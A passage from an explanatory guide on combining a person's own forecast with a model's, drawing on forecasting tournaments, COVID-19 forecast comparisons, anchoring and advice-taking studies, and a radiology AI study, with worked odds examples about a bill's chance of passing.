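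The researcher's starting point matters when they consult a second model. Suppose that 25% of bills like the one in the running example become law, and that the researcher started from this base rate and reached 60% after following the debate. The regression gives 30%, which reflects the same 25% plus some facts about this bill. The average of the two forecasts is 45%. Both are above the base rate, so both contain some evidence that the bill will pass, even though they seem to conflict.

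Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, make this easier to see. The base rate of 25% is odds of 1/3. The researcher's 60% is odds of 3/2, which is 4.5 times as high, and the regression's 30% is odds of 3/7, which is 9/7 times as high. If the researcher and the regression used entirely separate evidence, the right way to combine them would be to apply both multipliers to the base rate:

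1/3 × 4.5 × 9/7 = 27/14

These odds correspond to a probability of about 66%, which is higher than either forecast.

The calculation fails if the evidence overlaps. A researcher who has followed the bill probably knows who its sponsors are and which stages it has passed. Those facts are in the regression too, so multiplying would count them twice. If the overlap were complete, the regression's 30% would add no new evidence about the bill, although it might show that the researcher had weighed the old evidence badly.

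The Good Judgment Project faced the same problem when it pooled forecasts. For many people working alone with different information, it made their average forecast more accurate by moving it further from 50%. Tetlock gives the example of raising a 70% average to about 85%, and he admits that the method sometimes went badly wrong. Mellers and colleagues found no reason to make this adjustment for teams of superforecasters, because the members had already shared and discussed what they knew.

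### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested formal models directly by having teams build systems that combined human forecasts with automated ones. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports how one of these systems, SAGE, performed on 398 questions between April and November 2019. The questions covered politics, disease, economics and science, and stayed open for 87 days on average. Forecasters had to predict, for example, the price of gasoline in Nairobi that November.

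The rules kept the models simple by barring researchers from choosing or tuning one by hand for a particular question. Researchers also sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the question opened. About 45% of the questions concerned a single series of numbers, such as a price or an interest rate. For these, SAGE relied mainly on ARIMA, a standard method that projects a series from its own past values and past forecast errors.

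The human forecasters were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $20 for each weekly session of at least five forecasts. SAGE randomly assigned 547 of them to three groups:

- 190 people saw charts of past data.
- 158 people saw the charts and the ARIMA model's forecast.
- 199 people could also switch models, change the range of data the model used, or adjust its forecast.

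Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool, who saw neither charts nor models and worked on a different website.

SAGE then pooled the human forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with better records, and added the models' forecasts. In the version that scored best, a model counted as much as eight people of average skill on questions about a data series, and as much as four on other questions.

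Each side could submit 40 official versions of its pooled forecasts. The best version from SAGE, the hybrid system, had a Brier score of 0.3065 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the control group's best had 0.3398. SAGE's error was about 10% lower, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

### Where the hybrid's advantage came from

This result seems to show that adding models to a crowd cuts its error by a tenth. In their review, Mellers and colleagues say that the approach was more accurate than human forecasters alone. To find out where the gap of 0.0333 came from, Benjamin and colleagues rebuilt the best hybrid one step at a time, starting from the control group's forecasts.

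| Step | Share of the gap explained so far |
|---|---|
| Pool the control group's forecasts by SAGE's method | 31% |
| Add the forecasts of SAGE's own participants | 97% |
| Add the models' forecasts to the pool | 100% |

The first step involved no forecasting model. SAGE's method did better mainly because it pushed the pooled forecasts less far towards 0% or 100%, especially early in the season. The second step doubled the crowd, from the control's 538 people to 1,085, because the best hybrid used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. Adding the models' forecasts to the pool accounted for only the last 3% of the gap, or about 0.001 on the Brier scale.

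The models may have contributed more than that, because 357 of SAGE's 547 participants could see a model's forecast on some questions before making their own. Any benefit from seeing those forecasts would show up in the second step as a human contribution. In a separate analysis of the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, Benjamin and colleagues found that pooled forecasts from people who could see model forecasts had 6% better Brier scores than those from people who could not. Adding a model's forecast at the pooling stage improved the score by another 2% to 3%. The differences were in the same direction throughout the competition, but neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

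The competition shows that the SAGE system as a whole beat the control system. This result is weak evidence about the value of the models, because the two systems also differed in their websites, pooling methods and number of people.

The small gain from pooling is surprising at first, because the people and the models did well on different questions. On 153 questions that all the models covered, the best model beat the average human forecast but did slightly worse than the best pool of people who had not seen any model. The correlation between that model's scores and that pool's scores was only 0.3.

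Part of the explanation may be that the models had little weight. On a question with 100 recent human forecasts of equal weight, a model that counts as eight people makes up only about 7% of the combined forecast. Many of the forecasters had also already seen a model. When Benjamin and colleagues removed some people from the pool at random, accuracy fell less if the pool included models.

A researcher working alone is more like one of the smaller pools. Applied literally to one person of average skill, SAGE's rule would give the model eight-ninths of the weight on a question about a data series. That is probably too much, because people in a crowd share many errors, so the eighth person adds less than the first. But the rule does suggest that a model deserves more weight when it is combined with one person's forecast than with a crowd's.

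Benjamin and colleagues compared questions by topic, data and type, and found no clear pattern in which ones suited a model. Late in the season they trained an algorithm to predict which model forecasts would beat the human pool. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty or unsuitable data, which a forecaster can sometimes spot by looking at the series.

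### Who gained from seeing a model

The results for individuals were less encouraging than those for the pools. Benjamin and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average for each question and lower scores were better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
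| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best median score, although it had the least information. People who saw models did better than the control group only at the 25th percentile, the score that the best quarter of results equalled or beat. That gap was wider on questions with charts, where the 25th-percentile score was −0.618 for those who saw the model and −0.545 for the control group (lower is better). Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

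"Skilled" here means the better-scoring end of a group of paid online workers, who were not superforecasters. Scores varied more among people who saw the model (standard deviation 1.143) than in the control group (0.958). So the model may have helped some people and misled others, which would improve the 25th percentile without improving the average.

The adjustable model brought no clear benefit. The designers had hoped that people would trust a model more if they could change it, but participants rarely changed it. Training worked better than adjustability. SAGE randomly gave some people half an hour of instruction on probability, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. They forecast more accurately than people who had read general articles about forecasting. The experiment does not separate the effect of the lessons about models from the effect of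 those about probability.

The 2019 models were also little help on many political questions. Tetlock said that year that algorithms struggled with questions such as whether the United States would be at war with Iran the following week. He did not expect this to last forever, and language models, which can read the news, have since widened the range of questions that automated forecasters can attempt.

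### Forecasting an epidemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people and well-developed models forecast the same numbers every week, which allowed a closer comparison. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected human forecasts of cases and deaths over 21 weeks from October 2020. They compared this crowd of forecasters with an ensemble, which combined an average of five models from other research groups into a single forecast. The crowd was small, with a median of six people per forecast.

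Forecasters gave ranges as well as single figures, so Bosse and colleagues used a score that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the ensemble's on cases but 26% higher on deaths.

The difference makes sense given what each side knew. Germany announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing rules on 11 November. No forecast anticipated the turn in reported cases that month, but the human crowd adapted fastest, possibly because people had heard the news. Deaths follow cases after a delay, and a model can estimate both the delay and the share of patients who die. People seem to find that relationship hard to judge by intuition.

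The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. Researchers who trust their own central estimate over a model's may still benefit from using the width of the model's range.

Adding the human forecasts to the ensemble improved its forecasts of cases but mostly worsened its forecasts of deaths. Including one of the team's own models, which predicted deaths from earlier cases, would have made the ensemble more accurate, even though the model's error was 22% higher than the ensemble's. A weaker forecast can improve a combination if it tends to be wrong in a different direction. The benefit appeared when the ensemble took the median forecast and mostly disappeared when it took the mean.

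Other comparisons also give mixed results. In earlier work by Farrow and colleagues, cited by Bosse and colleagues, people beat models at forecasting two US flu seasons but did slightly worse on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease then new to the Americas. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports that pooled human forecasts often beat computational models. In *Chimeric forecasting*, a study of US cases and deaths, the human pool did about as well as the pool of models, while individual people did slightly worse than individual models. A lone researcher should therefore not assume that they can forecast as well as a crowd.

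A follow-up in Britain, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, tested judgment as an input to a model. Over 12 weeks in 2021, some participants forecast cases and deaths directly. Others forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and a simulation converted their answers into cases and deaths. The converted forecasts did about as well as the direct ones for cases and worse for deaths. Armstrong and Collopy ranked this use of judgment highest, but it brought no gain in this trial.

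## Forming your own estimate before you look at the model

Many forecasters in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition saw a model's forecast before giving their own. Nobody had recorded what they thought beforehand, so researchers could only estimate the model's influence by comparing these forecasters with others who had not seen its forecast. A researcher working alone has no comparison group. If the researcher in the running example sees the regression's 30% before settling on 60%, they may never arrive at 60%, and they will have no independent forecast to combine with the model's.

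### The procedure

The forecaster should take these steps in order:

1. Write down an estimate before running the model or reading its output. For the bill, this is 60%.
2. Write down a range. On a yes-or-no question, it covers the probabilities that the forecaster would still find reasonable, say 45% to 75%. For a quantity such as next year's sales, it should contain the outcome a stated share of the time, such as 80%.
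3. List the main reasons for the estimate.
4. Choose a rule for combining the two forecasts, such as a simple average, and note what would justify an exception.
5. Look at the output, apply the rule, and make any further change only for a stated reason. Keep the first estimate, the model's output and the final forecast.

Writing down an estimate before seeing the model's number protects it from anchoring. A list of the reasons behind the estimate helps the forecaster avoid double counting. If the list includes the bill's sponsors and the regression also uses them, the forecaster can see the overlap. Fixing the weighting rule in advance stops the forecaster from choosing a weight after seeing which answer it gives.

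The range shows how serious a disagreement is. The model's 30% lies well outside the researcher's 45% to 75%, so the researcher cannot claim afterwards to have expected something like it. A range also guards against false confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes revising a best guess from revising the spread of outcomes around it, and examines how advice can worsen overconfidence. According to research summarised in *What's the Difference?* (2026), advice close to a person's first estimate raises their confidence even when it barely changes the estimate. If the regression had given 58%, the researcher might have felt much surer of 60%, even if both numbers came from the same facts.

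A forecaster who has already seen the model's output can ask a colleague who has not, without mentioning the model's number or their own. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people included an anchor, a number that could sway the answer, in 20% to 50% of their requests for quantitative advice. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that people are more likely to include an anchor after thinking a question through, because their own view then comes to mind more easily.

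### How a number pulls an estimate

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45% (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). An irrelevant number had a large effect, since a 55-point gap between the anchors produced a 20-point gap between the estimates.

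*Anchoring and Adjustment* reports that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. It also describes a study in which Strack and Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States. Absurd anchors such as 1215 influenced answers as much as plausible ones such as 1905.

One cause seems to be that people dislike adjustments that feel extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. Most of the studies varied how far people could move from the anchor. A move of five units feels more extreme when the limit is five than when it is 14. Estimates stayed closer to the anchor when moving away felt more extreme. A researcher who starts from the regression's 30% may hesitate to double it, even though 60% seemed unremarkable before they saw the output.

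Knowledge of the subject weakens anchoring. *What have I just done?* describes a study of Germans estimating prices around the time the euro replaced the mark. Anchors swayed their estimates more in euros before the change, but more in marks several months after it, when they had adapted to the euro.

Unlike a number on a wheel, a model's forecast contains evidence, and people do not always stay too close to it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024), a review of forecasting software, cites a 1995 experiment by Lawrence and O'Connor in which people moved too far from a good statistical forecast. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach and could revise their forecasts after seeing a statistical forecast, temperature data or both. They used the new information, but not as well as they could have, and they did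 not learn to give the temperature data more weight over time.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. A regression on 560 of these judgments gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not that made them more accurate.

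### How far machine forecasts moved tournament forecasters

In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues measured how much a model's forecast influenced people's own in an earlier season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Over about seven months, unpaid volunteers forecast quantities such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. All saw charts of past data, and a randomly chosen group also saw an ARIMA model's forecast.

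Abeliuk and colleagues assumed that each forecast y mixed the person's prior belief x with the machine's forecast m:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

If α is 1, the person ignores the machine, and if α is 0, they copy it. The researchers could not observe anyone's prior belief, so they used the forecasts of the group without the model as a stand-in. The average α was 0.86, so people moved about 14% of the way towards the machine's forecast. For the bill, that would be a move from 60% to about 56%.

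Even this small pull made the forecasts more alike. Their average variance was 0.073 among people who had not seen the model and 0.052 among those who had. The second figure is close to the 0.054 that the equation predicts, since pulling everyone 14% of the way towards the same number multiplies the variance by 0.86².

People gave the model more weight when it confirmed what they already believed, meaning that its forecast was on the same side of 50% as the group's own and at least as close to certainty. If the group's forecast was 60%, for example, a model forecast of 75% would confirm it and one of 30% would not. This bias was nearly twice as large among the less skilled half of the forecasters. The more skilled half relied on the models more overall and were better at recognising when a model would help.

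Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias had a stronger effect than anchoring. They acknowledge that a high α could reflect either confidence in one's own view or distrust of the model, and that confirmation bias may have hidden some anchoring. The volunteers had also seen the charts the model used, so they may have changed their estimates little partly because its forecast added little new information. In a later season, pooled forecasts from people who could see models scored 6% better, so a model's influence may still be useful even when it is small.

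### The pull of one's own first number

Psychologists usually study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise. The weight they give the advice is how far they move towards it, divided by the gap between the two original estimates. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

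If an adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is usually around 50%, but people tend to give it less. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's.

People sometimes give advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. People moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice if they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they believed it came from other participants. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and the researchers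 expected the opposite.

| Source of the advice | Share of the distance moved | Same move from 60% towards 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (Abeliuk and colleagues) | 14% | 56% |
| Other people (Logg and colleagues, photograph) | 30% | 51% |
| Adviser of unstated quality (Bailey and colleagues) | 37% | 49% |
| AI system (*Stuck on Suggestions*) | 44% | 47% |
| "Algorithm" (Logg and colleagues, photograph) | 45% | 47% |

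The studies used different tasks and methods, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range. In a recent experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts as city managers. They moved their forecasts about 40% of the way towards a single piece of advice, which is near the top of the range, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert.

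People's preference for algorithms weakens when the alternative is their own judgment. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy US national security professionals with forecasting experience were even less receptive, giving little weight to advice from any source. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants, though that comparison rests on only three questions.

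People also lose trust in a model after they see it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people forecast how well business students had done or how many airline passengers had left from each US state. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (their own or, in one study, someone else's). The model was more accurate in every study. People who first saw both forecasters' results were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results, even though 83% of the first group saw the model do better. Seeing a person's larger errors did not reduce trust in that person in the same way.

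These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm perform, and such people were also fairly willing to use the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. A researcher who has used a regression for a year has seen it miss, and will remember a bill that passed after the model gave it a 30% chance. But if the model is well calibrated, about three in ten such bills should pass. It is more useful to compare the model's average score with the researcher's on the same questions.

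### Does writing an estimate down make it harder to give up?

Recording your own estimate first could make you less willing to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's conclusions along with the image, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their answers, and they agreed less with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so seeing its conclusions from the start improved their accuracy, but only slightly, because they also followed its mistakes.

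People's confidence in their first answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a reasoning task in which people sometimes disagreed with an AI. They switched to the AI's answer in 82% of those cases when they were least sure of their own, and in 36% when they were most sure. The pattern held after controlling for whose answer was right, but the data come from only 27 people.

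But people hold on to their opinions even if they never write them down. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group gave an estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then revised their own. A "blindfolded" group saw six estimates but wasn't told which food they were for, so its members couldn't form their own opinions.

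| Method | Average error, in calories |
|---|---|
| First estimate, without advice | 91 |
| Own estimate, revised after seeing five others | 76 |
| Blindfolded, with six estimates | 66 |
| Simple average of the six estimates | 55 |

The students who knew the food kept their first answer about half the time. With six opinions available, they were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions. In a second study, students who knew the food saw six estimates without first giving their own, and their average error was again 76. So having an opinion was enough to make them use the advice badly, even when they hadn't written it down.

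Other experiments suggest that estimating first improves accuracy. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who received advice before forming a view with people who received it afterwards. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. Those who saw good advice first tended to move away from it, as if they had to add something of their own. When the advice was extreme, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40, they stayed too close to it. People who guessed first were more accurate overall, although both groups did better than people without advice.

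The order has mattered less in experiments with AI advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite three studies in which people recorded a prediction before seeing the advice. One found a marginal gain in accuracy, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice. There is therefore little reason to expect the order alone to improve the final estimate much.

The larger benefit of recording an estimate is that it can be combined with the model's by calculation. In the calorie study, the simple average of the six numbers on the students' screens had an error more than a quarter lower than the students' own. A researcher who decides beforehand to average will report 45% for the bill, however attached they feel to 60%. Equal weights suited the calorie study because all the estimates came from similar people, but a model may deserve more or less than half the weight. Choosing the weight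 before seeing the model's output prevents the researcher's attachment to their first number from influencing it.

### Why resist a good model?

Collins objects that following a good model is not a bias. He discusses experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told them that an AI was 85% accurate, then reversed some of its predictions so that it was right only 58% of the time in the first experiment's test. People who trusted the AI made mistakes, but they acted reasonably given what they had been told. In the second experiment, measures that made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

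Collins thinks the usual problem is that people move too far from good models. He cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify it slightly. Collins re-analysed its data and found that people who could freely change ten of the model's forecasts made them less accurate on average.

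This objection is right about the accuracy of a person's final number. If the model is more accurate than the forecaster, and the forecaster has no information the model lacks, moving towards the model's forecast helps, and copying it helps more. But a person's forecast can be accurate without adding anything when combined with the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's forecasts of some quantity have an average squared error of 100 and a person's unaided forecasts have one of 144. Neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated.

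| What the person does | Squared error of the person's forecast | Squared error after averaging it with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without seeing the model | 144 | 61 |
| Moves halfway to the model | 61 | 65 |
| Copies the model | 100 | 100 |

Averaging the copier's forecast with the model's changes nothing, because the two are identical. The independent forecaster is the least accurate of the three alone but improves the average the most. The person who moves halfway has already combined their own estimate with the model's well, and averaging again makes the result slightly worse by giving the model three-quarters of the weight. In practice, people and models share some errors, so an independent forecast helps less than it does in this example.

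Looking at the model first does more harm when many people see the same one. Pooling their forecasts then counts the model many times, and the errors they share don't cancel. The same problem affects tests of AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a system can match a prediction market by looking up the price, and proposes measuring how much it improves on the crowd instead. Language models add about half as much to an outside forecast once they have seen it.

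The procedure keeps two estimates because they have different uses. The researcher should act on the one that takes the model into account and put the one made without it into the average.

### Anchoring inside the model

Writing down 60% first creates a risk if the same person also builds the model. Suppose the first run gives 30%, which looks wrong to the researcher. They drop the bills from before a change in legislative procedure, and the output rises to 41%. Recoding one of the stages raises it to 49%, and adding a variable for media coverage raises it to 57%. They stop there because the model now seems sensible. Each choice may be defensible, but the researcher looked for problems only while the answer was far from 60%. Averaging 57% with 60% then counts the intuition twice, once openly and once through the modeling choices.

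Feddersen's experiment offers some indirect evidence on what happens when people can change a model's components. Online workers adjusted forecasts of Walmart sales. Showing them the components of each forecast, such as the trend and the weekly cycle, reduced harmful adjustments, but letting them change those components directly produced the most harmful adjustments. The workers were not trained modellers, and the experiment did not test whether they were adjusting towards an answer they already had in mind.

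The simplest protection is for the researcher to write down which past bills to include, which variables to use and how to code them before running the model on the current bill. They can still develop and test the regression on past bills, as long as they do not calculate the current bill's probability until these choices are final. Physicists call this kind of precaution blind analysis.

Some inputs are judgments, such as a rating of how strongly party leaders support the bill. It helps to have one person rate these inputs without seeing the model's output, and another person run the model. The person rating the inputs also should not know the researcher's own estimate of 60%. These precautions matter most when many of the inputs are guesses, as in the AI Futures Project's model.

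Researchers should still correct mistakes in the inputs after settling on them. A surprising output may reveal that someone entered a date wrongly or counted the same bills twice. But researchers should check just as carefully when the output agrees with them, and record the forecast before and after every change. The record will then show whether all the later corrections move the model towards 60%.

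## Finding out what you know that the model does not

By now the researcher has recorded two forecasts for the bill, the model's 30% and their own 60%, along with the reasons behind the 60%. They need the reasons because the right final forecast could be 30%, 60% or even 72%, depending on the evidence behind each number.

### Three right answers from the same two numbers

The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose that 20% of comparable bills become law, which is odds of 0.25. The regression raises this to 30%, or odds of 0.429, because the legislature has been passing more bills lately. (This bill's sponsors and progress are average, so they change nothing.) The researcher's 60% is odds of 1.5. Here are three ways the researcher could have reached it:

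- The 60% is noise. It contains no evidence about the bill, so the right forecast is the model's 30%.
- The researcher took account of the base rate, the trend and a private fact, meaning one that the model does not use. The 60% already includes everything in the model, so it is the right forecast. The private fact has multiplied the model's odds by 1.5 / 0.429 = 3.5.
- The researcher took account of the base rate and some private facts but overlooked the trend. Both forecasts now contain something the other lacks. Multiplying their odds includes the base rate twice, so the researcher divides by it once: 0.429 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 2.57, or 72%. This assumes that the trend and the private facts are separate evidence.

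Someone who already knew about the trend and still used the last calculation would count the trend twice and forecast 72% instead of 60%. Averaging gives the private fact too little weight. That fact should multiply the model's odds by 3.5, but the 45% average has odds of 0.818, only 1.9 times the model's.

The expected cost of a wrong forecast, in Brier points, is the squared distance from the right one.

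| Forecast | Cost if 30% is right | Cost if 60% is right | Cost if 72% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.176 |
| 45% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| 60% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 72% | 0.176 | 0.014 | 0 |

The average has the smallest worst-case loss of these four forecasts, so it is a sensible choice for a researcher who has no idea where the 60% came from. A researcher who can list the reasons behind the 60% can usually do better, but people tend not to use this advantage. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their forecast with an algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they have valuable private information.

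### The strike-out list

A researcher can use the list of reasons as follows:

1. Write each reason behind the intuitive forecast on its own line.
2. Cross out every reason that the model already uses.
3. Set aside any reason that does not name a fact.
4. Start from the model's forecast, and judge only how much the remaining facts should change it.

For the bill, the list might look like this.

| Reason behind the 60% | Does the model use it? | Decision |
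|---|---|---|
| The legislature is passing more bills lately | Yes | Cross out |
| The bill has a fair number of sponsors | Yes | Cross out |
| It has cleared its committee | Yes | Cross out |
| The mood seems favourable | No, but it names no fact | Set aside |
| Party leaders agreed yesterday to hold a vote | No | Keep |

Starting from the model's forecast also helps a researcher who had overlooked the trend, because the 30% already includes it.

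General familiarity with a subject is a weak reason to keep an item. Feddersen describes a 1988 study by Edmundson and colleagues that compared forecasters who knew both the product and the industry with others who knew only the industry. Only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate.

Crossing out a fact is harder when the model captures it indirectly. The regression has no variable for leaders' agreements, but it does count sponsors, and leaders may mostly schedule votes on bills with many sponsors. If so, the model's forecast already includes part of an agreement's effect. To find the rest, the researcher should compare bills with and without an agreement that have similar values on the model's variables.

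Suppose that, among past bills the model put near 30%, leaders had agreed to hold a vote on 70% of those that passed and 20% of those that failed. Knowing about such an agreement multiplies the odds of passing by 70/20 = 3.5, which raises the forecast from 30% to 60%. Across all past bills, the figures might be 70% and 10%, because many of the failed bills also had few sponsors. Using that ratio of 7 would raise the forecast to 75%, which is too high because the model already takes the number of sponsors into account.

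Few researchers will have such exact figures, but they can estimate the two percentages separately. If a researcher's best estimates were 50% and 25%, the agreement would only double the odds, and the forecast would be 46%. In a study by Webby and colleagues that Petropoulos and colleagues cite, splitting an adjustment into easier judgments made it more accurate. Giving forecasters a database of outcomes from similar past situations also helped.

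Estimating the size of the effect is especially useful when evidence is weak. Feddersen also describes an experiment in which people kept acting on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. If rumours of passage and rumours of failure are both that reliable, hearing that the bill will pass multiplies the odds of passage by 62.5/37.5 = 1.67 and should raise a 30% forecast to 42%.

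### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

Organisations that use people's judgments as inputs to an algorithm usually ask them for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking instead for a "private information adjustment", which is how much the person thinks the algorithm's forecast should change because of information they have and the algorithm does not use.

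When people make random errors, asking them only for an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast provably leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a complete forecast. To give a complete forecast, a person has to weigh the public information, which the algorithm also has. People do this inconsistently, and their errors become part of the forecast. Someone who gives only an adjustment does not need to weigh the public information.

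In a simplified version of the argument, the effect of the private facts varies between cases with a variance of 1. The person makes random errors with a variance of u when weighing public information and v when weighing private information. An algorithm that receives a complete forecast can subtract the part that the public data predict, but both kinds of error remain. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the facts, the algorithm gets 1/(1 + u + v) of the accuracy that the private facts could add. If it receives only an adjustment, it gets 1/(1 + v), because the adjustment leaves out the errors in weighing public information.

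| Error on public information (u) | Error on private information (v) | Gain from a complete forecast | Gain from an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 25% |

The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues derive. Asking for an adjustment has no advantage if the person is perfectly consistent. The advantage grows as people use public information less consistently, and shrinks as they use private information less consistently. Controlled experiments with students and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers supported these predictions.

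A researcher who has already written down 60% can try to work out how much the private facts changed that estimate by making a second one from the model's facts alone. If the second estimate is 40%, the private facts must have multiplied the odds by 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25. Applying the same factor to the model's 30% gives 49%. This works only if the researcher weighs the model's facts the same way in both estimates. Judging the effect of the leaders' agreement directly, as in the strike-out list, avoids the problem.

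To add private information to a model's forecast, a person has to know what the model already uses. A researcher who built the regression can check its variables, but someone working with a published forecast may have only a short description of the method and can easily add a fact the model already includes. This approach is also of little use when the private information is a vague impression whose effect the person would judge differently from day to day.

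### When experts treat shared evidence as separate

People who know what information a model uses may still fail to allow for its overlap with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists knew that an AI system estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. They always saw the X-ray and, in different rounds, also saw the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the diagnoses of a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

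The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But the radiologists also had something to add, because seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A statistical combination of their unaided judgments and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain when they combined the evidence themselves. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

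Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. Ideally, b and d both equal 1, and the factor reflects only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. In the version that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b was lower than d). They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

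A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, so this error alone cannot make the AI's help harmful. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own can make it harmful. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, recognises it as harmless and estimates 10%. The AI reacts to the same shadow and gives 40%. If the radiologist has already considered everything the AI used, the estimate should stay at 10%. But the odds at 40% are 2.67 times the odds at the 20% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence will multiply their own odds by 2.67 and move to 23%.

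Agarwal and colleagues found that, because of these errors, most cases were better left to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

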